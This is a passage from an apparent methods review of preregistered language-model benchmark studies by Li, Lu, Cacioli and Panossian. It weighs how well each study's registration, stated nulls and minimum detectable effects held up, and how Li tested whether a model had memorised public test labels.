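However, Li had already used the test set. The original registration covered a model trained on all 2,657 training articles. Li tested that model and then, about 15 hours after the registration, filed an amendment replacing it with a model trained only on the 1,431 articles whose licences allowed an open release. The criteria stayed the same, and the new model had not yet been run on the test set. But Li already knew that the original, closely related model had beaten Gemma by 0.208 on the same questions, so the new model was very likely to pass.

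The amendment discloses three choices that drew on the earlier test results: using no larger base model, never passing uncertain answers to Gemma, and the starting effect size for the power calculation. Such choices can tune a model to one test set, but the possible gain here is small compared with the model's 5.2-point lead over Gemma. The model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so picking the best of ten equally good models would inflate the winner's score by about 1.3 points, or less if they make similar mistakes. Never passing uncertain answers to Gemma may even have lowered accuracy, since passing on the least certain 10% would have raised it from 92.7% to 93.4%, though Li gives no interval for this difference.

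### Which practices each study used

| Study | Outside registration | Null | Stated MDE | Verdict on the main registered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | No | For renamed labels, not for the number of reorderings | Yes, for three comparisons | Two confirmed, one downgraded |
| Cacioli | Yes | Yes, but apparently only for the direction of change | No | Supported |
| Panossian | Yes, by timestamp | Yes | No | Not supported |
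| Li | Yes | Yes, for calibration | Yes, for the comparison with Gemma | All four criteria met |

Neither Cacioli nor Panossian states an MDE. Cacioli's table lists a "minimum detectable" change for a single question, but this is the cut-off for significance, not an MDE. Lu and colleagues had neither a null nor a frozen threshold for their main finding about rankings. Li used all three practices, though some information about the test set was already known. Only Panossian's main result went against the author's hypothesis.

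### When the answers are already public

The questions and answers of a public benchmark exist before anyone registers a plan, whereas nobody can know a drug trial's outcomes before the patients take the drug. Registering a benchmark study can therefore show at most that the plan came before one set of predictions. It could not show even that for Lu and colleagues' comparison of older models. They call such tests "confirmatory in discipline rather than prospectively registered". Freezing the analysis stopped them from changing it later, but readers can't tell whether an interesting result led them to choose it.

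Registration doesn't prevent a model from having seen the answers during training. How much this matters depends on the claim. Cacioli's finding that Qwen 3 answers many questions differently from Qwen 2.5 holds even if Qwen 3 memorized some of the answers, but a claim that Qwen 3 is better at physics might not. Panossian's experiment is the least exposed to this problem because it compares programs with each other and has no answer key to leak.

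Li's claim is more open to the objection that the model had already seen the test set, because the test labels have been public since 2019 and the developers of both base models have not published their training text. Li therefore registered further tests and how their results would be interpreted. Without the article, the model's macro-F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.438, so it needs the text. As Li points out, this doesn't prove that the model never saw the test set, since a model trained to answer from articles may do badly without one. The title alone raised macro-F1 by 0.094, either because titles often state results or because the model remembered the trial.

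Swapping the treatment and the comparison creates questions whose answers are not in the public labels. A model that follows the question should change "increased" to "decreased" and vice versa. Li's model did so in only 67% of cases. The other 33% could reflect memorized labels or a tendency to ignore which treatment comes first.

Li notes that testing on trials published after the base model's release would be cleaner. If the true lead over Gemma is close to the observed 0.183 and new articles vary as much as the old ones, roughly 100 articles would give 80% power to confirm the lead. If the true lead is half as large, the same power would require about 400.
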